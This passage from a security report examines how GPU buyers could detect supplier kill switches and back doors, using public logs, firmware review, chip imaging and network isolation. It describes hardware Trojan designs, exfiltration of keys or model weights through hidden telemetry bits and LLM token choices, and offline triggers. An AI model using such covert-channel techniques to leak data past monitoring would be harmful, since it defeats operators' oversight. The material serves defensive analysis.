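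A public log records a bad release but doesn't prevent it. Each entry is only a hash, so researchers also need the file to inspect the release. An extra entry stands out only if the log has few entries. A supplier like Huawei, which had five current versions of one product for four British customers, could probably have added a sixth without causing much surprise.

### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

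Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes the fullest published design of this kind for AI, a service announced in 2024 that handles AI requests too large for an iPhone or a Mac. The servers, which Apple calls nodes, use Apple's own chips. A phone encrypts each request so that only the nodes it chooses can read it, and it chooses only nodes whose attested measurements match a release in a public log. If Apple put unlogged software on a node, that node would not receive a key to anyone's data.

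Apple also removed much of the remote management that most data centres rely on. The nodes have no remote shell, the command line used to control a distant machine, and no interactive debugging tools. Nobody can load additional software onto a node while it is running. The nodes also have no general-purpose logging system, and only measurements that Apple has specified in advance can leave the machine. Apple explains that administrators often have sweeping access during an outage and that it is very hard to limit what they do with it, so it left the access out instead of writing rules for its use.

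The design also makes it hard to target an individual. An outside company relays the requests and hides the user's internet address, and the equipment that assigns requests to nodes has no information about who sent them. An attacker who had taken over one node could read some requests but could not steer a particular person's requests to it.

Apple promised to publish the software of every production release, including an unencrypted copy of the firmware that starts the chip. Most of this is binaries, with source code for only some security-critical parts. Apple has up to 90 days after logging a release to publish its software, unless the relevant update comes out sooner. A malicious release would appear in the log at once, but researchers might have to wait three months to find out what it did.

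To attract scrutiny, Apple built a research environment that runs the nodes' software on a Mac, published a detailed security guide and extended its rewards for reporting flaws to the service. The rewards go up to $1 million, according to Techstrong IT. They give researchers a strong incentive to look for flaws, but they aren't evidence of how thoroughly the software has been examined.

For someone who distrusts Apple, the main weakness is that Apple makes almost everything, including the phone software that checks the log. Apple could remove the check in a phone update. Researchers can examine the phone's software too, so Apple would run a second risk of being discovered, but an ordinary user could not prevent the change. A customer who rents GPUs has more control over this check, because the customer can write the software that decides whether to accept an attestation result.

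Apple's design protects privacy but doesn't guarantee availability, because Apple owns the nodes and can switch them off at any time. For a GPU owner who fears a kill switch, the log would be the most useful part to adopt, but it would have to cover the GPU's own firmware.

### What GPU owners can inspect

Nvidia has opened the kernel part of its driver rather than the code where reproducible builds would help. An operator can read, change and compile the kernel part and run their own build, so they don't need a reproducible one.

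But the kernel code only passes messages to the GPU. The firmware that acts on them is closed and does much of the driver's work, so even with an "open-source driver", an operator can't read much of the code that controls the GPU. Nvidia's signed manifests partly substitute for a log because they list the approved measurements, but they don't commit Nvidia to a permanent public record, since it can revise them.

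Caliptra is an attempt to open the lowest layer to outside review. It is a root of trust that companies can build into processors, GPUs and storage devices. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* (2025) lists AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia as the project's founders. The project publishes the specification, the firmware and the code that describes the circuits. On a GPU with Caliptra, outsiders could read the design of the part that takes the first measurements, a part customers otherwise have to trust without inspecting.

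They would still have to trust the supplier to build the chip to the published design, and Caliptra's published design covers only the root of trust. Caliptra could correctly measure a closed file of GSP firmware without revealing what the firmware does. The CHIPS Alliance says version 2.1 adds support for code that the chip's owner has endorsed. If a GPU maker used this to require the owner's approval as well as its own, a stolen signing key would no longer be enough to install new firmware.

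It is harder to say which chips on sale contain Caliptra. After the launch in 2022, SemiAnalysis' *Caliptra* predicted that Microsoft and Google would require it in all the computing, networking and storage-control chips they bought. ABI Research's *How Open-Source Frameworks Are Quietly Displacing Proprietary Security IP Blocks* reports that cloud providers are increasingly embedding it. Both describe a trend, but a buyer needs to know whether a particular model contains it. Nvidia announced the H100 some months before the Caliptra launch, and the H100 starts from Nvidia's own closed processor, the FSP. The H20 belongs to the same generation and presumably starts the same way. Nvidia engineers were still among the project's speakers at an industry summit in October 2026, according to the CHIPS Alliance (2026), but their participation does not show that Nvidia's products use Caliptra.

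The industry also has a much lighter version of the Huawei centre. The Open Compute Project, in which large data-centre companies share hardware designs, runs a scheme called S.A.F.E. for independent firmware reviews. Its *OCP S.A.F.E. Program* lists GPUs among the devices the scheme is meant for. The supplier hires an approved security company, which begins with a threat model and then reviews the product. According to IOActive's *OCP S.A.F.E. Cybersecurity Services* (2026), the supplier receives a confidential full report, and the reviewer signs a short one for publication.

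Microsoft and NCC Group, which carries out such reviews, differ on what a published report means. Microsoft describes the reviewer's signed statement as attesting to the quality of the component. NCC Group says that nobody passes or fails, and that the scheme assures customers only that a review took place by a standard method. NCC Group's reading is safer. Semiconductor Engineering's *How OCP S.O.L.I.D. Completes The Data Center Security Picture* describes a companion set of design requirements, and future reports should be able to confirm that a component meets them.

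A S.A.F.E. review of Nvidia's GSP firmware would be useful. If the short report gave the firmware's hash, an operator could compare it with the GPU's attestation report and confirm that an outsider had examined that exact version. But the threat model shapes the review, and a supplier paying for the review is unlikely to list itself as an adversary. HCSEC, by contrast, worked to priorities that the NCSC helped set, and re-examined each product about every two years. Even so, the board complained in 2021 that a contractual matter had limited the NCSC's freedom to choose what HCSEC examined.

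### Reading firmware without the source

An operator who cannot get the source can try to work out what the binary does. Skilled people do this by hand, as Dragon Sector did with the Polish trains. The work is slow and expensive, but AI has begun to make it cheaper.

Grabowski, Strzaliński and colleagues (2026) tested this in *We hid backdoors in ~40 MB binaries*. They added back doors to open-source network programs, including a web server and a remote-login server, and compiled them. They gave AI agents the binaries and standard reverse-engineering tools, but not the source code. To succeed, an agent had to find the back door and point to its location.

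Quesma's *Can AI find backdoors in raw machine code?* reports that the best models found 49% of the back doors. One of them, Gemini 3.1 Pro, also raised false alarms on 17% of clean programs, while a version of GPT-5.2 found 46% with no false alarms. A model from March 2025 found only 21%. These models all date from early 2026 or before, so current ones would probably do considerably better.

False alarms matter because a server contains so much firmware. Nvidia's sample inventory for a DGX B200 lists 66 items. At a false-alarm rate of 17%, an operator who checked them all would get about 11 false alarms, and each might take an expert days to investigate.

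The quieter model is more useful. Suppose an owner thinks there is a 5% chance that some firmware contains a back door, and the model, which finds 46% of back doors and never raises a false alarm, reports nothing. By Bayes' rule the chance falls to

0.05 × 0.54 / (0.05 × 0.54 + 0.95 × 1) ≈ 2.8%.

That is a modest gain, but a pass from attestation would have left the figure at 5%.

GPU firmware would be a harder test. Grabowski and colleagues say that their back doors were not particularly sophisticated and that a skilled person could have found them fairly easily, but a supplier would hide one better. Network servers are familiar programs, whereas little public material explains how Nvidia's control processors work, so an agent would have trouble telling an odd but harmless command from a dangerous one. No agent can read firmware that the supplier has encrypted. AI has made closed firmware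 easier to read mainly for people who can already access it, so encryption has become a larger obstacle to outside review.

### Which supplier attacks would come to light

The table assumes that the supplier cooperates with the check in question and that competent people carry it out.

| Attack using the supplier's powers | Source review | Independent rebuild | Public log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shut-down command in everyone's firmware | Probably exposes it | No, source and binary match | Preserves the evidence |
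| Special firmware for one customer | Only if reviewers get that version | Yes, if the customer's copy is compared with the reviewed source | Yes |
| Code added during the build, as at SolarWinds | No | Yes | Preserves the evidence |
| Corrupted compiler | No | Only with a different compiler | Preserves the evidence |
| Weakness disguised as a mistake | Perhaps the weakness, but not the motive | No | Preserves the evidence |
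| Hidden circuit | No | No | No |

A public log would probably be the easiest improvement for Nvidia to make, because the company already publishes signed measurements and logging them would not reveal any source code. The log would make it risky to send one customer special firmware, which is what a secret government order would most likely require. It would not help find a command that had been in every copy of the firmware from the start, so somebody outside Nvidia would still have to read the source code.

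The back door most likely to survive source-code review would be a deliberate weakness disguised as a mistake. A reviewer who had spotted the weak hash function in AMD's microcode signatures would have reported it as a mistake. That would still help the owner, because the supplier would have to fix the flaw whatever the motive. But HCSEC's reviewers found several hundred flaws in 2018 and more the next year, and nobody knows how many they missed.

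## Physical inspection of chips for hidden circuits

A hardware Trojan is a malicious change to a chip's circuits. Firmware review and attestation cannot find one because they do not examine the circuits. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, 2026) points out that no update can remove one either. The most direct way to find one is to inspect the silicon.

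### Where a Trojan could enter

Engineers describe a chip's circuits in a kind of code, often using ready-made blocks bought from other companies. Software converts the description into an arrangement of standard cells, small units that each perform a simple operation or store a bit. The resulting layout file gives the position of every shape on the chip. A factory turns this file into masks, which work like stencils, and uses them to print each layer. Nvidia designs its GPUs, but other companies, chiefly TSMC in Taiwan, manufacture them.

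According to *A2* (Yang, Hicks and colleagues, 2016), different teams usually carry out these steps, even within one company, so a rogue engineer could interfere at any of them. Dorschel and colleagues note that tampering at the factory could take just one employee with access to the files, or an intruder in the system that receives them.

| Stage | Who could make the change | Would the final layout file contain it? |
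|---|---|---|
| Design | The supplier, one of its engineers, or someone who has corrupted its design software | Yes |
| Purchased circuit blocks | The company that sold the block | Yes |
| Fabrication | A factory employee, or someone who intercepts the file on the way there | No, the supplier's own copy would be clean |
| Packaging and shipping | Someone who swaps the chip for another | No |

The last column matters because inspectors usually look for differences between the chip and the file.

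A supplier that wanted a kill switch would probably put it in signed firmware rather than a hardware Trojan, because it could send the firmware to one customer and withdraw it later. A circuit in the design goes to every buyer and stays in the chip as evidence. A Trojan makes more sense for someone who cannot sign firmware, such as a factory employee, or for a supplier that expects owners to refuse updates.

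### How small a change can be

Manufacturers add impurities called dopants to silicon to control how it conducts electricity. *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans* (Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues, 2014; first presented in 2013) proposed a Trojan that changes only the dopants in existing transistors and adds no circuitry. Becker and colleagues tried it on the design of the random-number generator in Intel's Ivy Bridge processors, according to Threatpost's *Researchers Develop Undetectable Hardware Trojans*. A weakened generator could expose whatever a server encrypts, as in the Juniper case.

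The altered circuit looks correct on every wiring layer, so most imaging would miss it. Some tests compare a suspect chip with a "golden" chip known to be good, but Becker (2013) asked how an inspector would get one.

Dopant changes can only alter circuits that already exist, which makes it hard for an attacker to build a complex trigger with them. Yang and colleagues argue that ordinary testing is therefore more likely to detect these changes.

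Yang and colleagues at the University of Michigan designed a Trojan, called A2, with a much better trigger. The circuit collects a little electric charge each time a chosen wire switches. The charge normally leaks away, but if a program makes the wire switch fast enough for long enough, the charge builds up and the circuit gives that program full control of the processor. A2 can require only one extra logic gate (a basic element of a circuit), which fits into the empty space that chip layouts usually contain, while a conventional digital counter would need hundreds of gates to do the same job.

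The researchers had a small open-source processor manufactured with A2 inside. The attack worked, and varied ordinary test programs did not trigger it. Checking the design code would not have revealed A2, because the attacker adds it after the code is finished.

On a rented GPU, a customer's program could act as a similar trigger and would look like any other workload. But A2's added circuitry has to occupy space that the layout file shows as empty, so a good enough image of the chip should reveal it.

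### Four chips and their layout files

In the best public test of such imaging, *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (2023), Puschner, Moos and colleagues compared four chips with their layout files. Moos had designed the chips earlier and had them manufactured. Nobody could add a Trojan to a finished chip, so Moos altered the files instead, as Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* explains. This creates a mismatch between the chip and its file, just as adding a Trojan to the chip would.

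Moos made ten changes per chip, or 40 in total among 3.4 million cells. In four places on each chip, the file showed unused filler where the chip had a working cell. In the other six, the file showed a different cell from the one on the chip. The rest of the team, who did not know where the changes were, milled and etched away the silicon from the back, photographed the lowest layer with a scanning electron microscope, and wrote software to compare every cell with the file.

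| | 90 nm | 65 nm | 40 nm | 28 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells | 453,850 | 571,060 | 917,819 | 1,467,851 |
| Area | 2.09 mm² | 1.85 mm² | 1.05 mm² | 0.96 mm² |
| Added cells found | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Replaced cells found | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| False alarms | 136 | 6 | 15 | 360 |
| Imaging | 34 hours | 23 hours | 53 hours | 36 hours |
| Computing | 2 hours | 3 hours | 5 hours | 4 hours |

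The sizes in the top row name manufacturing generations, and smaller numbers mean denser chips. In total, the team found 37 of the 40 changes, with 517 false alarms. This took about 146 hours of imaging and 14 hours of computing. All three misses were replaced cells on the densest chip. Dust caused some of the false alarms, and on the 28 nm chip a single speck or hair could hide a whole row of cells.

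The team found every added cell, which is encouraging for detecting a Trojan like A2. However, the planted cells were ordinary ones, not designed to escape notice, and the team did not test changes to dopants.

### Cells that look alike

The three misses could have come from poor images or from cells that really look alike. Dorschel and colleagues reexamined the same images to find out which. They reduced each cell to the positions of its vias, the vertical metal connections that appear as bright dots, and combined up to 50 examples of each cell type to remove noise.

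Their method found all 24 replaced cells, including the three the first team had missed. False alarms about replaced cells fell from 343 to 91 on the 28 nm chip. On the 65 nm chip they rose from 6 to more than 5,000, because the software misidentified bright specks as vias.

The original changes were random, but a real attacker would choose them carefully. Dorschel and colleagues therefore compared every pair of cells that had the same width but did different things. On the 28 nm chip, five pairs had identical via patterns. The 90 nm and 40 nm chips had one such pair each, and the 65 nm chip had some that were nearly identical. Most of the closest pairs were opposites, in which one cell outputs a 1 whenever the other would output a 0.

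To show the danger, the researchers altered the layout of another small open-source processor. Swapping two cells in a 28 nm version disabled the check that keeps ordinary programs out of protected memory. They did not manufacture the altered chip. This Trojan would be easy to catch in use, since any program that tried something forbidden would succeed. A version that waited for a trigger would need many more swaps.

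Better microscopes alone won't solve this problem, because identical patterns will still look identical in a sharper image. Imaging that makes dopants visible might distinguish the patterns in some of the pairs, but Dorschel and colleagues expect it to be expensive and difficult across a whole chip. They also predict that the problem will be worse in newer chip generations. That is plausible, but they had only one chip from each generation, so the evidence for a trend is weak.

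A chip's designer, unlike its buyer, can avoid this problem by not using cells that look like another cell. Leaving out nine types of cell made the 28 nm processor only 0.013% larger and barely affected its speed or power. An attacker could still insert one of the excluded cells, but it would no longer look like the cell it replaced. If the same holds for newer chips, Nvidia could make its GPUs easier to inspect with almost no effect on their size, speed or power.

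### From test chips to a GPU

Nvidia's H100 has 80 billion transistors on 814 mm² of silicon, or about 98 million per square millimetre. The average area per transistor is a square about 100 nm wide. The chip has almost 850 times the area of the 28 nm test chip and much finer features.

At the speed of the 28 nm experiment, one electron microscope would need about three and a half years to photograph an H100. A government with 40 microscopes could finish in about a month, which would be expensive but feasible. However, the H100's finer features would probably need slower scans. The University of Florida's *Trojan Scanner* (2021) lists imaging times for one chip 1.5 mm square from under a minute to almost 31 days, depending on the settings.

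There would also be many more false alarms. Scaling up the original 28 nm rate by area alone gives about 300,000, which would take 5,000 hours to check at a minute each. Photographing a second GPU would remove many of them, because dust rarely lands in the same place on two chips.

Infrared imaging can inspect a chip without destroying it. Silicon is transparent to infrared light, so a modified digital camera can photograph the lowest metal layers through the back of the chip. *Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon* (Huang, 2023) showed that this works even after a chip is in a finished product, if the package leaves the back of the silicon exposed. Manufacturers mount large GPUs face down, with the back of the silicon towards the cooler, so an inspector could probably try this method after removing the cooler.

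The drawback is low resolution. Ordinary lenses cannot show detail much finer than half the wavelength of the light, which is about 0.65 micrometres for an infrared microscope that uses 1.3-micrometre light. A square of that width on an H100 would contain about 40 transistors, so the microscope would not show a circuit as small as A2.

Infrared imaging can still rule out larger additions. Huang's *On Reading SRAMs in IR Images, and Establishing Bounds on Trust* (bunniestudios, 2026) examines a 22 nm chip, the Baochip-1x, for hidden memory, which an attacker could use to store malicious code. The images show every block of memory and the circuitry around it, though not single bits. A designer could hide several kilobytes in an uninspected chip, but Huang thinks that at most a few dozen bytes could escape this inspection, and only if the attacker could get the factory to make a custom memory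 block.

X-rays can show much finer detail. *The Naked Chip* (Levi and Aeppli, 2022) describes a method that moves a chip through a narrow X-ray beam from a synchrotron, a particle accelerator the size of a large building. A computer works out the three-dimensional wiring from the way the X-rays scatter. As a test, the researchers put a small flaw into the design file of a 16 nm chip, and the difference between the file and the X-ray image was obvious.

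The record resolution for X-ray imaging of a chip is 4 nm, which is fine enough for current GPUs. But according to Paul Scherrer Institute's *New X-ray world record*, the sample was less than 5 micrometres wide, and the researchers had to cut it out of a chip. Laboratory machines that don't need a synchrotron are improving quickly. In *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector*, Fonseca, Levine and colleagues (2026) scanned part of a 130 nm chip in about 10 hours, compared with about 240 hours using their previous detector. They also had to grind the chip thin first, so a GPU would no longer work after being scanned this way.

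The last column of this table assumes one machine working without a break at the speed already demonstrated.

| Method | Finest detail | Area and time | Time for an area the size of an H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electron microscope | A few nanometres at best | 0.96 mm² in 36 hours | 3.5 years |
| Synchrotron X-rays, coarse | 500 nm | 0.09 mm² in 30 hours | 31 years |
| Synchrotron X-rays, fine | 19 nm | About 0.0016 mm² in 60 hours | 3,500 years |
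| Laboratory X-rays | 75–80 nm | About 0.0004 mm² in 10 hours | 2,600 years |

Levi and Aeppli expect brighter X-ray sources and better optics to provide up to 10,000 times as many X-rays one day. Scanning a square centimetre at 250 nm resolution would then take under 30 hours, and scanning an H100 about ten days. They write that eventually "no flaw, failure, or fiendish trick will be able to hide". That is too optimistic, because their method mainly shows wiring and a dopant Trojan leaves the wiring unchanged. *High-resolution, Data-driven 3D X-ray Imaging of Microchips using Ptychography* (Aidukas, Phillips et al., 2025), which Levi and Aeppli co-wrote, acknowledges that high-resolution X-ray imaging is still too slow for large-scale inspection.

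### How many chips to inspect

Electron microscopy destroys the chip, so an owner can inspect only a sample. Suppose that a share *p* of a large batch is altered and an inspector picks *n* chips at random. The chance that all of them are clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To have a 95% chance of catching at least one altered chip, the inspector needs this to be no more than 0.05, which gives

*n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*)

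If 1% of the chips are altered, the inspector needs 299. If 0.1% are, the number rises to 2,995.

These figures assume that an inspection never misses an altered chip. If it finds the alteration only with probability *d*, then *p* × *d* replaces *p* in the formula:

| Share altered | Every alteration found | Half found | One in ten found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 5 | 29 |
| 10% | 29 | 59 | 299 |
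| 1% | 299 | 598 | 2,995 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5,990 | 29,956 |

"Half found" is the rate for replaced cells in the original 28 nm experiment.

At a rough price of $30,000 per H100, destroying a sample of 299 GPUs would cost about $9 million. Photographing them all would take more than 1,000 years of microscope time. The required sample is only slightly smaller for smaller batches. An owner with 1,000 GPUs, ten of them altered, would still need to destroy 258, about a quarter of the purchase.

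The top row is more encouraging, and it may be the most realistic one for tampering at the factory. A mask prints the same pattern on every chip, so a Trojan in the masks would be in every chip made with them, and thoroughly inspecting one or two could be enough to find it. Tampering is more likely to affect only a small share of chips if somebody swaps them during shipping or alters a special batch for one customer, and sampling is poor at finding such targeted attacks.

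The table's figures also hold only if misses are random from chip to chip, as when a speck of dust covers the altered cell. If inspectors miss a change because the new cell looks the same as the old one, they will miss it on every chip. If an attacker is equally likely to have used a visible change or an invisible one, even 10,000 inspections cannot raise the chance of catching the attack above 50%.

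An owner could combine the methods by photographing every GPU in infrared, looking for any that differ from the rest, and sending those and a few others for electron microscopy. This should catch a crude substitute chip at a tolerable cost, but it probably wouldn't catch a change as small as one added gate.

### A faithful chip and an honest design

Imaging can show whether the factory built what the designer drew, at least for visible changes. The experiments with microscopes did not address whether the design itself contained malicious circuits. Puschner and colleagues assumed that every step before manufacturing was free of Trojans. Dorschel and colleagues likewise excluded disloyal employees at the design company, corrupted design software and malicious purchased design blocks.

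If Nvidia had designed a shut-down circuit into the H20, the circuit would also be in the layout file, and a correctly made chip would match that file. Imaging is therefore most useful to Nvidia itself, as a check on its manufacturers. It could also help a customer who trusts Nvidia but not the companies that make and ship the chips, if Nvidia gave the layout file to a laboratory that both Nvidia and the customer accepted.

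A Chinese laboratory with many H20s but no layout file could do much less. It could compare the chips with one another, but this would reveal only a chip that differed from the rest, not a circuit that they all share. Or it could try to reconstruct the design from images by identifying the cells, tracing the wires between them through more than a dozen layers, and then working out what billions of transistors do. A circuit that waits for a particular 128-bit number is hard to recognise as a back door, because processors routinely compare numbers.

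The layout file alone would not be enough either, because it records the shapes on the chip but not their purpose. The laboratory would also need the design code that produced the layout, and people who could understand it. Even then, it would have the same difficulty judging intent as the reviewers of Huawei's software.

The Baochip-1x shows how the two checks can work together. At least part of its design code is public, so Huang could count the memory blocks in the code and confirm that the chip had the same number. For a GPU, the natural place to start would be a root of trust with a published design, such as Caliptra. If the supplier also published the layout of that block, a laboratory could compare a small part of the chip with a design that outsiders had already read.

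## Tests from outside the chip: network isolation, traffic monitoring and timing

An operator who cannot read a GPU's firmware or inspect its circuits can still control the server's network connections. Covert remote access requires privileged code, a trigger and a communication path, and the operator can close most paths and monitor the rest. Blocking a connection works regardless of who signed the firmware, so isolation can be as effective against the supplier as against an outside attacker. It does not protect a tenant who distrusts the operator, because the operator controls the firewall.

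### Closing and watching the paths

A GPU server usually has at least two routes to the outside world, the host's network connection and the BMC's. The operator can put every BMC on a separate management network that only a few administrators' computers can reach. Each BMC should have its own port and cable rather than share the host's.

The safest rule for the host is to block all outbound connections except those to a short list of approved addresses. Blocking only inbound connections is not enough, because a back door can itself open a connection to the attacker, as the one in SolarWinds' Orion did. A firewall that let the Orion server reach only approved addresses would probably have stopped the attackers from using the back door, even though the customer had installed the tampered update.

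If the supplier is the adversary, the approved list has a gap, because the supplier may be on it. An operator that uses Fleet Intelligence has to let the agent send encrypted data to Nvidia. The agent's code is public, but the GPU's closed firmware supplies many of the readings the agent sends. Suppose a server sends 100 readings a minute and the firmware hides one bit in the last digit of each. The firmware could then leak a 256-bit encryption key in under three minutes, and an audit of the agent would not detect it.

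The operator can also record the traffic with a network tap, which copies everything that passes along a cable to a separate machine. This is more reliable than recording on the server, where a compromised driver or network card could leave some traffic out. Nvidia also sells network cards and switches, so an owner who suspects Nvidia should buy the recording equipment from another company.

Storing all the traffic between GPUs is impractical, since a single 400-gigabit link at full speed carries about 4.3 petabytes a day. Management and outbound traffic is much smaller. At an average of 10 megabits per second, it comes to 108 gigabytes a day, which is easy to store. Encryption hides the contents of this traffic but not its destination, time or volume. If researchers later discover a back door and publish the addresses it contacts, an operator can search old recordings for those addresses.

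### Updates and attestation without a connection

The strictest option is a site with no outside connection at all. Firmware updates and attestation still work there, because neither needs a live link to Nvidia. A careful operator might proceed as follows:

1. Staff download the firmware, Nvidia's reference values and its list of revoked certificates on a computer elsewhere.
2. They check the signatures and compare the hashes with those that other customers received.
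3. They carry the files in on a disk, or send them through a data diode, a link that physically allows traffic in only one direction.
4. They install the firmware on a spare server and test it before updating the rest.
5. A verifier inside the site sends each GPU a nonce, receives the signed report and compares it with the imported reference values.

In confidential mode, according to NVIDIA's guide to its attestation software, the user or the site's control software must use a command to set a GPU to ready for work after it passes attestation. The operator therefore makes the final decision on site.

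The main drawback is delay. If staff import the revocation list once a month, the verifier may keep accepting a revoked certificate for up to a month. Security fixes also arrive late, though fewer attackers can reach the flaws in the meantime. The site also needs an accurate clock, because a wrong date can make a valid certificate look expired.

Bringing files in by hand makes it somewhat harder for a supplier to target one customer. If the operator gets the firmware through an intermediary, the supplier may not know where the file is going. But each GPU has a unique identity, so the supplier could send everyone the same file with a hidden list of chips to disable.

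### How much a narrow channel can carry

Few sites are perfectly isolated, so it helps to know how long a secret would take to get out through a small leak. That time is the secret's size in bits divided by the channel's speed in bits per second. An AI model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, is about a terabyte, or 8 × 10¹² bits.

| Speed of hidden channel | 256-bit key | One terabyte |
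|---|---|---|
| 1 bit per second | About 4 minutes | 250,000 years |
| 1,000 bits per second | A quarter of a second | 250 years |
| 1 million bits per second | Under a millisecond | 3 months |
| 1 billion bits per second | Under a microsecond | 2.2 hours |

Limiting outbound traffic is therefore a strong defence against theft of a large model but a poor one against theft of a key. If an operator caps all outbound traffic at 10 megabits per second, a terabyte takes at least nine days to leave, even if all the traffic is stolen data. A stolen key is useful only to someone who also has the encrypted data, perhaps from a copied backup, so changing keys frequently limits the damage. An outbound limit does not stop a shut-down command, which travels inwards and needs only a few bits.

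Data can also leak through the GPU's legitimate output. Language models usually choose each word partly at random, and firmware that could influence those choices might hide a bit in each. An answer of 500 words could then carry a 256-bit key to whoever asked the question. Leaking a terabyte this way would take 44 years at a million such answers a day, and the thief would have to collect them all.

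### A bus inside a mountain

The best recent model for testing a suspect product in isolation is a 2025 trial of electric buses, described in Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses*. Ruter, which is responsible for public transport in Oslo and the surrounding area, took a brand-new bus from the Chinese company Yutong and a three-year-old one from the Dutch company VDL into a mountain at Sandvika. Bus-News gives the test's name as "Lion Cage". Unplugging a network cable can't isolate a bus that has its own mobile connection. The site blocked all radio signals, according to Møller in *Oslo transit authority tests cyber risks in Chinese electric buses*, so the engineers could examine the buses without outside interference.

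Ruter wanted to know whether the buses could spy on passengers and whether the supplier could interfere with the driving. The cameras had no internet connection. The VDL bus could not receive software updates over the air, but the Yutong bus could, through a Romanian SIM card. The same connection reached the control system for the Yutong bus's battery and power supply. Ruter concluded that "in theory" Yutong could stop the bus or make it inoperable.

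That finding concerns access. Ruter does not report that anyone stopped the bus remotely, and Møller writes that it found no evidence of misuse. According to Sustainable Bus' *Yutong responds to cybersecurity allegations*, Yutong replied that it sends updates only with the operator's explicit approval, and that they cover comfort, interface and diagnostic functions, not vehicle control. Fortune (2025) reported that Yutong also told a newspaper it encrypts the data and uses it only for maintenance and improvement. Ruter and Yutong could both be right if the connection reaches the power system but the current software prevents updates from changing that system. A later update might remove that restriction.

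The comparison cannot show that Chinese buses are riskier than European ones, because the Chinese bus was also three years newer. A new European bus with over-the-air updates might have given the same result. Ruter also reports that experts found flaws in a Chinese update platform that Yutong used, and that the provider has since fixed them. Those flaws could have let in an outsider, so the risk did not depend only on Yutong's intentions.

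Ruter's response is a good example for GPU owners. The bus had only one outside connection, so Ruter could isolate it fairly easily. Ruter is also adding a mechanism that delays incoming signals so its staff can inspect updates before they reach the bus. A GPU server has more outside connections, and its owner may not be able to read an encrypted update, however long it is delayed.

### Undocumented radios in solar inverters

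A firewall can't block traffic on a path the operator doesn't know about. In May 2025 Reuters reported that American experts who take grid equipment apart to look for security problems had found undocumented communication devices in some Chinese-made solar inverters, which connect solar panels to the electricity grid. According to the report, which The Watch reprinted, over the previous nine months they had also found such devices, including cellular radios, in batteries from several Chinese suppliers. Utilities usually put firewalls around inverters, but a cellular radio would bypass those firewalls.

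The Reuters report relied on two unnamed people, who would not name the manufacturers or say how many devices they had found. Reuters could not establish how many inverters the experts had examined, so nobody can calculate how common the devices were. Schneier (2025), in *Communications Backdoor in Chinese Power Inverters*, called the story "short on fact and long on innuendo". The US Department of Energy told Reuters that such functions might not be malicious but that buyers needed to know about them.

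Later government warnings added little public evidence. In August 2025 the US highway agency told authorities to list their inverters, scan them for unexpected radio signals and remove any undocumented radios, according to TimesLIVE's *US warns hidden radios may be embedded in solar-powered highway infrastructure* (2025). pv magazine quotes a complaint that the advisory was unclear about which equipment was suspect. A rail-safety alert from the Office of Railroad Safety (2026) cites the Reuters story, so it provides little independent confirmation.

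In July 2026 the US communications regulator added foreign-produced inverters to its list of equipment that threatens national security (FCC, 2026). *US government bans foreign-produced inverters* (Touriño Jacobo, 2026) reports that the decision blocks new models from every foreign country but doesn't affect inverters already installed. The decision shows how seriously the government takes the risk, but it isn't a finding about any particular radio. DW reports no known case of anyone using Chinese-made inverters to shut down part of a European grid.

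To show that a radio was a back door, the experts would have had to publish its model number, what it was connected to, whether it had a working mobile subscription, and how the inverter responded to a message. Without evidence of that response, readers could not rule out that the radio was a part left over from another version of the product.

The method still suits GPU servers. A radio needs power and an antenna, so it is far easier to find on a circuit board than a few extra gates are on a chip. An owner could examine a sample of boards and run one server in a shielded room with a spectrum analyser to detect radio signals. The analyser would miss a radio that did not transmit during the test, but a thorough examination of the board would probably find it.

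### Triggers that need no connection

A GPU at an isolated site still receives data to process, and that data can contain a trigger. A hidden circuit could respond to a particular 128-bit pattern in a photograph that a customer uploads, or in a web page that the operator has collected for training. Ordinary testing would almost certainly not activate the circuit. There are 2¹²⁸, or 3.4 × 10³⁸, possible patterns, and a terabyte of random data has about 8 × 10¹² places where the right one could start, so the chance that the data contains it is about 1 in 4 × 10²⁵.

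The operator cannot filter out a pattern it doesn't know. Software turns text into numbers before the GPU sees it, which may happen to break the pattern, but an attacker who knew the software could allow for that. The attacker does lose some control, because without a way to get data out they cannot confirm that the trigger arrived, and a pattern in a public web page might shut down GPUs they wanted to keep running.

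A back door triggered by a timer needs no outside input. An owner can test for the simplest kind by setting the clock on a spare server a few years ahead. This test would not detect a circuit that counts the GPU's own clock cycles. At 1.5 billion cycles per second, a 57-bit counter takes about three years to fill. But if the circuit cannot save its count, every loss of power resets it to zero, so switching each GPU off once a month would keep the counter from filling.

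### Chips that stop without a new licence

Network isolation would trigger a shutdown in a chip designed to stop when it loses outside contact. Nvidia's vGPU licence check similarly slows a virtual machine that loses contact, and Foster's planned bill would require advanced GPUs to have a licence to operate.

In most proposals for enforcing such licences in the chip, often called offline licensing, a regulator or the supplier signs a small file that names one chip and allows it a fixed amount of time or computing. The chip checks the signature, counts down as it works, and slows or stops at zero unless it has received another file. A chip running continuously at 10¹⁵ operations per second would use up a licence for 10²¹ operations in about 11.6 days.

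The chip has to protect the count, or the operator could reset it or turn back the clock. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes a broader system with many of the necessary parts, including accurate timekeeping and control over how an AI chip is used. One version has an enclosure that can permanently disable the chip if somebody tampers with it. The system's stated aim is to let AI developers make credible claims about how they have used their chips and will use them. The same parts could also enforce a licence against the owner's wishes.

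If the chips fetch their licences over a network, an owner who disconnects them to prevent a remote shut-off also stops them from renewing their licences. With 30-day licences, every GPU at the site would stop within 30 days. A scheme could let staff carry licence files in by hand, as they do with firmware, but whoever signs the files could still refuse to issue the next batch.

Isolation is a good test for a hidden scheme that requires periodic renewal. An owner could run a few GPUs with no connection for 90 days and compare them with others that stayed online. If the isolated GPUs still worked at full speed, they probably did not depend on a renewal due within that time. The test would be fairly cheap and would give direct evidence about the chip without the supplier's help.

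### Timing a GPU

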